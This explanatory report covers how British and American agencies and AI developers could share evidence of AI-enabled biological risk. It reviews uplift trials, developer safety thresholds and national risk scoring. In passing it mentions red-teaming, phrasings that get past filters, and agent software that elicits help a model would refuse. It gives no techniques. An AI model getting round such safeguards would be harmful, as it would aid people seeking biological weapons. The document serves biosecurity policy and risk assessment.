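# Sharing AI-enabled biological risk between defence, health, police, intelligence and industry

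## Who deals with a biological threat, and where do AI companies come in?

Governments plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together. The planning involves soldiers, doctors, detectives and intelligence officers, who otherwise have little to do with one another. They need to work together because evidence of such a threat is usually spread across several organisations, and each piece can look unremarkable to the people who have it. In a biological case, a research laboratory may notice that stock is missing, a hospital may treat the first patients, a police force may hold an old complaint about the person responsible, and an intelligence agency may have come across his name abroad.

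Companies that build AI models now also hold some of the evidence about biological threats. They test whether their models could help someone do dangerous biological work, and they can see what their customers ask. Planners did not have these companies in mind when they drew up the older plans, and it is unclear whether the companies' evidence fits into those plans.

### The threat as officials describe it

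On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Among the ways people could misuse AI, he attached "greatest weight" to its potential to change the stakes on existing or new bioweapons, a danger he called "not yet realised", according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He said MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he reported no biological case.

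Answering questions afterwards, McCallum described two worries. The first was that AI could give dangerous knowledge to people who lack the skill to obtain or use it today. He pointed out that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for about 25 years and have not found them easy to get. The second was that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before. The first worry is mainly about amateurs. A new pathogen would more plausibly come from trained scientists, perhaps backed by a state, and the agencies that watch states are often not the ones that watch amateurs.

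It is hard to know how much weight to give McCallum's speech. He gave no probability and published no evidence, and the head of a security service has institutional reasons to warn. But he sees material that outsiders do not, and according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026), he told the audience that he was "not easy to alarm". The speech is therefore good evidence of how MI5 ranks the dangers of AI, but much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is. MI5 is setting up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to make such judgements more systematically.

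UK ministers had made a similar argument in July, in the yearly progress report on the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). They said that hostile states and groups remain interested in biological weapons, and that new technology makes the skills for high-risk research cheaper and easier to acquire. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in a Financial Times article, which also ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*, that scientists did not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. He also thought that scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

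### Some terms

McCallum's concern was that unsophisticated attackers might gain "a capability uplift" if AI "guardrails" failed. Both words have more exact counterparts in the field.

Biological uplift is how much more a person can do towards causing biological harm with an AI system than with other available resources, such as the internet. A model that reproduces a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the book. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison in a February 2026 paper, asking whether models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Researchers still dispute how strong the evidence for uplift is.

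Guardrails, usually called safeguards, are measures that keep people from misusing a capable model. Some are built into the product, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a classifier, a second program that screens requests and answers. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects. Other safeguards focus on users. Companies monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give only vetted users fuller access to sensitive capabilities, an arrangement known as trusted access.

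An AI developer trains a model. An AI deployer offers or uses a model, whether or not it trained it. For example, a software firm that builds a research assistant on another company's model is only a deployer. The distinction matters because the developer knows how the model performed in testing, while the deployer may be the only party that knows who the customer is.

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. The term covers laboratory instructions, but also reports that a particular model gives good help with a particular dangerous task. Defenders can use such a report to learn what to fix, but an attacker can use it to choose a model. Much of the difficulty in sharing AI findings comes from reports of this sort.

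### Five sectors

Many of the British defence scientists who study biological weapons work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, whose site at Porton Down also belongs to the country's planned network of biosecurity centres. Dstl leads the UK Microbial Forensics Consortium, a group of laboratories that tries to work out where an organism came from and whether someone engineered it. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans possessing biological agents for hostile use but allows protective work, so Dstl can keep dangerous organisms to test defences against them. Dstl has no power to search a house or isolate a patient. Its strongest reason for secrecy is that an attacker who knew what British instruments fail to detect would use that knowledge to avoid detection. Governments do publish laboratory findings when they want to hold another state to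 account. Britain and four European partners, for example, identified a toxin in samples from the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny and presented the result to the bodies that oversee the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

The health sector, which in Britain includes the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), sees patients and can spot patterns across their cases. Eight large hospital sites send UKHSA genetic data from patients' samples through a programme that has processed more than 6,000 samples. English law requires doctors to report suspected cases of listed diseases, and magistrates can order a person into isolation. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 makes UKHSA a "Category 1 responder", with duties to plan for emergencies and share information with other responders. UKHSA notes that others, such as the police, local authorities or other government departments, lead the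 response to most chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies. Health workers protect patients' identities, because patients might stop coming forward if they thought clinics reported to the police. But when someone has released a substance on purpose, NHS England's *Requesting and receiving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear (CBRN) countermeasures* says health organisations should work with the police or security services and support any criminal or forensic investigation.

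The police treat the same event as a crime scene. The National CBRN Centre (2023), a specialist body with a West Midlands Police address, is responsible for the joint guidance for the first crews to arrive, including the format they use to report an incident to one another. Detectives can arrest on reasonable suspicion, search premises under a warrant and ask a court to order a company to produce its records. Because they are working towards a conviction, they need to be able to document how evidence was handled at every step, and they say little before a trial. In his speech, for example, McCallum said that a pending prosecution limited what he could say about the murder of a politician in July.

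MI5 is the example for intelligence. It tries to find out who intends harm. Its officers cannot arrest anyone, and they need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judge to intercept someone's communications. The Security Service Act 1989 lets MI5 disclose information where its own work requires this or where it helps to prevent or detect serious crime, which leaves MI5 a good deal of discretion. It tends not to disclose, because doing so can expose an informant or a technique. Intercepted material normally cannot be used as evidence in court, so MI5 may be sure of something the police cannot prove. When McCallum took the job, he described the service's successes as "mostly invisible" but said it had to become more visible to open new partnerships (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address*, 2020).

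Industry used to mean drug manufacturers, private laboratories and the firms that make DNA to order. The DNA firms already have some responsibility for security. Britain has guidance on how they should screen orders and customers, and ministers are deciding whether to make it compulsory. AI companies have become involved more recently. At Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI developer, Dawn Bloxwich's team reviews and investigates suspicious activity across the company's models. A company like this holds the full results of its own tests and a record of what its users typed, neither of which any government collects for itself. Its powers come from contract, so it can refuse requests and suspend or close accounts, but it cannot search, detain or question anyone. Data protection law also restricts what it may pass on. It has its own reasons for secrecy as well, because a published description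 of a filter helps people get round it, customers expect privacy, and poor test results attract bad publicity.

The British government has also begun to bring AI companies into national biosecurity as suppliers of tools. In October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly credits for using their models, according to the government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab's first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Whether the companies also share evidence about their own models and users is a separate and more awkward question.

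The division into five sectors is a simplification. Britain's environment department, which is outside all five, handles animal and plant disease. In the United States, the FBI is both a police force and a domestic intelligence service, so it belongs to two sectors.

### Why biology is different

Most CBRN threats involve a material that people can detect and measure fairly directly. A meter can measure radiation, and many chemical injuries appear within minutes or hours. Governments could also measure the destruction of declared chemical stockpiles by weight, which the UK government's *Eroding norms and emerging threats* (2025) puts at more than 72,000 tonnes. Living organisms are harder to detect and measure because they multiply, many already exist in nature, and an infected person may feel well for days and travel a long way in that time.

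A deliberate outbreak also looks like a natural one at first. In *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, MacIntyre, Engells and colleagues (2017) argued that bioterrorism planners assume someone will recognise an attack, while health agencies assume by default that every epidemic is natural. In one of their historical examples, a religious group in Oregon deliberately infected more than 700 people in 1984, and public health officials ridiculed a local politician who suggested it was an attack. In another, American experts at first accepted the Soviet account of a natural outbreak after an accidental release in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. A checklist for telling deliberate outbreaks from natural ones existed in 2017, but few people in public health knew of it, and it missed many known cases when researchers tested it on past events.

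Things have improved since then, but less than one might hope. The British forensics consortium has put its first shared analysis tool into all its laboratories and has run a data-only exercise in detecting genetic engineering, but it does not expect to declare even an initial operating capability before 2027. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials and other experts, judges that the country is still not fully ready to identify who is responsible for the next attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

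Deliberate outbreaks are harder still to recognise because they are rare. At a 2022 meeting recorded in UKHSA's *International Forum* (2022), the agency's staff described CBRN terrorism as having a low probability but catastrophic consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that one outbreak in 10,000 is deliberate, and that a method catches 90% of deliberate outbreaks while wrongly flagging 1% of natural ones. Over 10,000 outbreaks it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. An official who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. The UK government's older guidance for clinicians, *Chemical biological radiological and nuclear incidents management*, says that "common things are common", but also tells them to alert the local health protection team immediately if they suspect a deliberate release. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they rely heavily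 on one doctor's suspicion. A tip from a police file or an AI company's logs could change the estimated probability of a deliberate release more than another laboratory test would.

Bloxwich pointed out that the information someone would use to make a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A question to an AI model about how a virus infects cells may come from a student, a vaccine researcher or, very rarely, someone who means harm, and the wording can be identical. An AI company that finds an unusual biology question generally hasn't found evidence of an offence, as police would if they found an unlicensed explosive.

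AI may also make lists of forbidden or restricted materials less effective, and CBRN control has long relied on these lists. The 2025 government paper warned that machine learning could create hazards nobody anticipated, which undermines the idea of a defined list. Inspectors can check a freezer for listed materials, but they have no comparable list of what a model might help someone do.

### Four kinds of information

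People in this field often use "sharing AI risk information" to cover at least four kinds of information, which differ in who has them, who can use them and what goes wrong if they leak.

| Kind of information | An example | Who usually has it first | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's capabilities | Novices with the model outperform novices with only the internet on a biology task | The developer, or a specialist tester | The developer; governments setting policy or preparing defences |
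| Failures of safeguards | A way of phrasing requests that gets past a filter | The developer, a deployer or an outside researcher | Whoever runs the filter, and other companies with similar ones |
| The conduct of users | One account asks repeatedly for help with a dangerous project | The developer or deployer that runs the service | The company; in serious cases the police |
| Threat intelligence | A known group is looking for people with laboratory training | Intelligence agencies and police; sometimes a company's investigators | Intelligence agencies and police; companies, if someone tells them |

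Information about AI capabilities need not name anyone, which removes most of the privacy problem. But it also gives police and intelligence officers, whose work focuses on people, nobody to investigate. The evidence is also indirect. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times, in the article that the Irish Times carried, that nobody can test biology "end to end", because no tester may let someone build a weapon. Testers therefore report a result on a substitute task, together with an argument about what it implies.

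A safeguard failure is very useful to an attacker on the day somebody discovers it and perhaps useless once the company has repaired the filter. Speed therefore matters more than it does for a capability finding, which may stay true for as long as the model is in use. Other developers may have the same weakness. Telling them quickly protects their users but also means more people know how to exploit it.

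Information about user conduct is the closest to ordinary police work, and it raises the hardest questions of privacy and error, because most people who ask alarming questions about biology have an innocent reason. It is also incomplete, because each company can see at most the conversations on its own service. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers described a non-biological case in which Boko Haram militants had used tools from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek) for purposes that included weapons engineering.

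Threat intelligence could give AI companies the missing context, but it would have to come from governments. An agency that knows a group is recruiting biologists could tell a company what to look for, but doing so might reveal how the agency found out.

A single incident can produce all four kinds of information. Suppose a user gets past a filter and receives an answer that the developer did not think its model could give. The company has learned about its filter, its model and the user, and an intelligence agency may recognise the user's name. No single recipient can deal with all of this. The engineers who can fix the technical fault have no reason to see the user's home address, and a detective has no use for the details of the fault.

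## What does a finding of biological uplift say, and how certain is it?

Because biological uplift is a comparison, its size depends on who took part in the test, what they had to do and which model they used. A headline number is of little use to a government that does not know these things.

### Three ways to measure it

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers can put the same questions to every new model and compare its score with those of human experts. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a trial researcher for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. A score like this shows that the model can answer questions that experts wrote, but not how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or notice a wrong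 answer.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, improvising questions and looking for ways around its safeguards. One success proves that a person of that skill can get that kind of help, but it doesn't show how often a less skilled person would. A failure proves less, because someone more patient might still succeed.

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to use either an AI model or the internet alone, and give both groups the same tasks. If the AI group does much better, AI is probably the reason. But a trial can overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. The participants are volunteers in a laboratory that someone else has stocked, whereas an attacker would have to obtain materials, avoid attention and join all the steps together. However, an attacker might also have years rather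 than weeks, or some scientific training.

### Trials in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for the stages of building a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.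 The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are one of their main safeguards.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. A gap of one person is well within chance, so the trial provided no evidence that AI helped people finish. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

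The partial results look somewhat better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or more than a doubling. The model put the probability that AI helped at least a little at about 85%. The team had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than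 the main result.

Multiplying the estimate across the steps of an attack would overstate the uplift. Three steps at 1.4 each would give nearly threefold uplift, but the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. People who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, and those who would have succeeded anyway gain little from help.

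A smaller study points the same way but adds little certainty. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons and research laboratory, to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which probably made the two groups harder to compare.

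The researchers called the study a pilot. It led them to think that uplift studies would rarely be large enough for conventional statistics, and that it was more useful to watch closely where AI helps and where it misleads. When they were preparing the study, for example, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio often told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An observer in the room can notice this kind of error, which a success rate would not show.

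### Larger effects at the computer

The effects are much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another. They did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. On a difficult virology benchmark they scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for the internet-only group and 22.2% for experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI.

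Zhang and colleagues summarise the overall effect as 4.16 times greater accuracy, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure seems to be a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

On one task the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and AI users did no better than the others. This suggests that AI helps partly by finding the right source, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so people who learned to use them better, or trusted them more, might gain more. About 90% of AI users gave no sign that safeguards had got in their way. This is worrying, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because people answering test questions do not look much like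 people planning an attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar result for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol in virology, compared with people using only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Assessors scored the protocols out of ten for feasibility, and specialists tested a selection in a laboratory to check the scores. AISI also found that models beat people with doctorates on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%, and gave better advice than experts when an experiment went wrong. The models still struggled to complete one complicated design task from start to finish.

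Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the 4.7 as "almost five times more likely", which is a natural reading but probably wrong. For illustration, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. An official who read only a second-hand summary could then think the effect was nearly twice its real size. The article also reported that unpublished AISI studies had found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That claim matters more for the argument about hands-on skill, but outsiders cannot weigh it against Hong's result until AISI publishes the design and the numbers.

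### Is the risk overstated?

The optimistic reading of these trials is that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing. Both groups in Hong's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it showed them what to do with their hands. AI users also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Experts had wrongly predicted a large effect, though benchmark scores had given them good reason to expect one. If specialists overestimated AI's help with tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, they may overestimate its help with an attack by even more. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition, 2026) notes that quite a few scientists think present measures are sufficient.

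Others think the trial's result mostly reflects the limits of the models at the time. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. They looked at a planning step that required no manual skill. The original paper had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as getting it right, but many of them had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people began the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed. That rate is a good deal higher than one would expect if poor manual skill were the main problem.

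The 41% may overstate how well others would have done with the same plan, because people who got the plan right were probably more able or more careful than the rest. It also describes only the AI group, so it doesn't measure uplift. The reanalysis does establish that bad advice was a substantial part of the problem, and developers improve their models' advice with every release. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes they found.

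Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. If they are right, the low completion rate for Hong's hardest tasks is less reassuring than it looks, and the much higher success rate at growing cells matters more.

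The dispute is also about who poses the risk. *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Digi24's Romanian summary of a Guardian report, cites Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London. She thinks AI can amplify the expertise of researchers who might make a pathogen more dangerous, rather than remove the need for expertise. According to the same article, experts see organisations that already have laboratories and staff as the more immediate risk. Trials with novices provide very little evidence about the risk from such organisations. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested uplift for people who already have biological training, although they would need the least additional help.

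The trials suggest that models from mid-2025 gave novices a lot of help with planning and modest help, if any, with practical work. They don't justify much confidence about the models available now. Hong's participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only towards the end. AISI's published results cover only models released by October 2025. Anthropic's Fable now passes most biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, but even that came several versions after those in Hong's trial. Active Site, the group that ran the trial, calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, partly because recruiting people, running the experiment and checking the results take longer than releasing a new model.

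The software around a model can also change the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that programs which let a model plan, use other tools and act on the output can make it more capable than it is alone, and can enable help it would otherwise refuse to give. A developer's test of its own chatbot may therefore miss what a deployer's research assistant built on the same model can do.

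### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, without waiting for certainty. They usually set thresholds in advance that describe which capabilities would require stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports on the models' safety tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model may speed up capable people's work without enabling them to make something new.

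Anthropic has also tested trained people, though only in a planning exercise. For an earlier 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Assessors judged none of the plans fully viable. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger, and the result fits Lentzos's view that AI helps people who already know a good deal.

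A company may find that its model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or be unable to tell. "Cannot rule out" describes the last case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Zhang and colleagues note that uplift in the company's own small trials contributed to that decision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but did not claim that it definitely had.

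A company that protects a harmless model too strictly will wrongly refuse some biologists, but it can relax the rules later. Protecting a dangerous model too loosely may cause irreversible harm, so it makes sense to act on such a judgement even when the probability of danger is fairly low. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, similarly told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast these capabilities will advance or who will exploit them first, but that governments can build preventive measures now.

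However, a company could truthfully say it "cannot rule out" danger from a model it had barely tested, or from one whose results were close to the danger threshold after months of trials. A good trial narrows the possibilities. Hong's interval, for example, leaves room for a doubling of success but makes a tripling unlikely for the models, tasks and people in that trial. An agency that receives this judgement needs to ask what the company tested, and what result would have led it to rule the danger out.

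### What a recipient can do with it

Suppose a police force learns that novices using a new model do about 1.4 times as well at a typical laboratory task as those without it, with an interval as wide as Hong's. The finding gives officers no suspect, place or date, and would be equally true if every user of the model were harmless.

By comparison, suppose a caller tells police that a neighbour has been talking about poisoning people and has bought laboratory equipment. The caller may be mistaken or malicious, but the tip includes a name and an address. Officers can check their records and visit the address, and they will often know within days whether to take it further. A hospital laboratory that finds a dangerous organism in a sample gives health officials stronger evidence, because they have a patient, a date and material that a second laboratory can retest. They can treat the patient,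 trace contacts and look for the source. In both cases, the recipient can resolve most of the uncertainty by investigating with powers it already has.

Only more testing will reduce uncertainty about uplift, so an agency cannot resolve it by investigating. The developer usually has the best access to the model and the full results. Agencies whose work doesn't depend on a particular suspect are best placed to use a finding. Health planners could use evidence of uplift when deciding which vaccines to develop first, and ministers could consider it when deciding whether to make screening of DNA orders compulsory.

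Intelligence officers can use a finding of uplift to reassess people they already know about. Suppose an agency knows of 500 people who want a biological weapon and gives each a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one. The expected number of successes is 0.05. If AI multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, that number would rise to 0.07. It would be about 0.04 at the low end of Hong's interval and 0.13 at the high end. The calculation is crude because it treats help with a laboratory task as help with a whole attack. But it shows that the importance of the finding depends heavily on how many such people there are and how close they already were to succeeding. Agencies know more about both than AI companies do, and the companies mostly have to design their tests without that knowledge.

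The age of a finding also matters, particularly when a trial finds little or no uplift, because every new model release makes that result a poorer guide to current risk. A finding of substantial uplift remains true for as long as people can use the model tested, and later models will probably be at least as capable. An agency that recorded Hong's main result as reassuring in February 2026 should by now have marked it as out of date. To do that, its staff would need to have recorded the trial's models, tools and safeguards along with the percentages.

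## How do governments bring defence, police, health and intelligence together?

Governments bring these sectors together to do two jobs. The first is assessing the risk of an attack before there is any sign of one, so that ministers know what to prepare for. This takes months and ends in a score. The second is deciding what to do about a particular letter, tip or group of patients, which may take only hours and usually depends on facts about one person or place. AI companies hold evidence relevant to both jobs. Findings about a model's capabilities mostly concern the people who score the risk, while reports about a user mostly concern the people who handle cases.

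### How Britain scores a risk in advance

The British government's main tool is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified study of the most serious dangers to the country. Its public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It omits some sensitive material but includes the method, which shows where each sector contributes.

Officials first choose which events to assess. They consult departments, the devolved governments, government scientists, academics and industry, and keep only events that would do substantial harm at a national level. They list a representative set of emergencies rather than every possible one, which is enough for most planning because many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or contaminated buildings. The 2026 register has 95 entries, including variants, according to the UK Government's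 *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Three of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, which emergency planners at Staffordshire Prepared (2026) list as smaller-scale, medium-scale and larger-scale. Because these entries combine all four kinds of weapon, the public register gives no separate score for a biological attack.

Each risk has an owner, a department or other government body responsible for scoring it. Officials and experts first describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is not a forecast. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. For an attack, the scenario must presumably assume something about what the attackers can make, so evidence about AI could already matter at this stage.

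According to an internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), once officials had agreed on a scenario, the government's emergency planning secretariat sent a spreadsheet to the department that owned the risk, which filled in the likelihood and impact. At least ten expert groups supported the work, including groups for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, security and human welfare. The sectors therefore advise the department that scores the risk, rather than voting on the score themselves.

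The owner estimates likelihood differently depending on whether someone would cause the event deliberately. For floods and accidents, it uses data and modelling to estimate the chance of the scenario over the next five years. There is far less data on CBRN attacks. For these, the owner weighs whether hostile people intend to attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable their targets are, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The owner looks only two years ahead for these attacks because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The published method gives no formula for combining the three judgements, but the result is a percentage, which officials convert into a score.

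| Likelihood score | Chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Impact also has a score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The owner considers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and disruption to essential services, and the most severe harms mainly determine the score. Expert panels from industry, local bodies, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessment. A single ministerial committee has overseen this area since July 2024, according to the UK Government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

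In the 2025 edition of the register, larger CBRN attacks had the top impact score but a lower likelihood than a pandemic, according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary from a professional body for business continuity. If the pandemic was then in the 5–25% band, as it is in the 2026 register, the owner must have put the chance of a larger attack below 5%, which means a score of 3 at most. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from the 2023 edition, gives some of the reasoning. Officials judged that terrorists in Britain were more likely to use knives, vehicles or improvised bombs, and noted that a large deliberate CBRN incident had never happened there, but said they could not rule out CBRN attacks. AI developers use the same phrase about their models, but the register also gives a score, which at least narrows the range of likelihoods.

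The percentages for an attack and a pandemic are not directly comparable, because the first covers two years and the second covers five. If the yearly chance of an attack stays the same, 5% over two years is about 12% over five, so an attack that scores 3 might score 4 if officials assessed it over the same period as a pandemic. The shorter period is reasonable, since nobody can say much about terrorists' intentions five years ahead. But a health planner would need to convert the attack figures before comparing them with those in the UK Government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025), in which UKHSA uses a similar method over a five-year period.

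AI enters the process indirectly. The UK Government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge rather than an event, and discusses it in the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 such risks. An MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the analysis already covered the challenges of AI, and he pointed to a separate AI risk register in the science and technology department. The government also requires the owner of each acute risk to show how chronic risks, including AI, make it worse. A finding of biological uplift could therefore change the CBRN score by raising the owner's estimate of what attackers can do. The government's only example of AI's effect on an acute risk is cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier.

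Even a real increase in the chance of an attack might not change the score. If the owner put that chance at 0.5% and AI multiplied it by 1.4, Hong's estimate for a typical laboratory task, the new figure would be 0.7% and the score would still be 2. With that multiplier, only an estimate already above about 0.71% would move up to 3. The true multiplier for a whole attack could be smaller or larger. Bands this wide are better for comparing different kinds of risk, such as floods and power cuts, than for tracking a gradual rise in attackers' capability. The public score could stay the same through several such rises, although the classified percentages would presumably show them.

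Industry is one source of ideas about which events to assess, and it has members on the panels that review the results, but it does not decide any score. Its influence probably depends on who is invited. For *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021), 41 participants met to list the research that British biosecurity most needed, and only one of them represented a business. That academic exercise was separate from the official assessment but drew on much the same community. Nothing in the published method would stop an AI developer from joining a CBRN panel, though its staff would probably need security clearance.

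### Deciding whether a threat is credible

In the United States, the FBI leads a set procedure when police receive a threatening letter. A 2003 presidential directive makes the Attorney General responsible for criminal investigations of terrorist acts and threats inside the country, and the FBI carries them out. The Department of Health and Human Services leads the federal medical response, while state and local health departments keep their own powers over patients. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes American authority for responding to emergencies, including chemical terrorism, as well defined, but the governance as complex.

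Suppose a newspaper receives a letter from someone who claims to have released a disease in the city. The newspaper calls the police, who call the nearest FBI field office. Each office has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator, an agent whose job includes getting to know local hospitals, laboratories and companies before any incident. The coordinator contacts specialists at headquarters, and they hold a conference call with the agencies whose expertise they need. For a human disease, these normally include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The Department of Agriculture may join if animals or crops are at risk, and defence laboratories can offer technical advice.

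The people on the call try to judge whether the threat is technically feasible, whether this person could carry it out, and whether their behaviour suggests that they mean it. These questions are close to the British categories of capability and intent, but they apply to one suspect rather than to everyone who might attack. The FBI then decides how credible the threat is and advises the field office on steps such as how to collect the letter safely and which laboratory should test it. Most threatening letters of this kind turn out to be hoaxes, so much of the call's value is in letting everyone stand down quickly.

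Having several agencies on the call helps because pieces of evidence that are weak separately can be strong together. In the earlier illustration, one outbreak in 10,000 was deliberate and only about 1% of the alarms were true. Suppose the police also have a tip of a kind that is 100 times as common with deliberate outbreaks as with natural ones. The tip alone would also raise the probability of an attack to only about 1%, but the tip and the alarm together raise it to about 47%. Health officials and police might each reasonably have done nothing on their own. This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. If news coverage of the outbreak prompted the tip, the tip adds much less, so the people on the call also need to ask where each piece of information came from.

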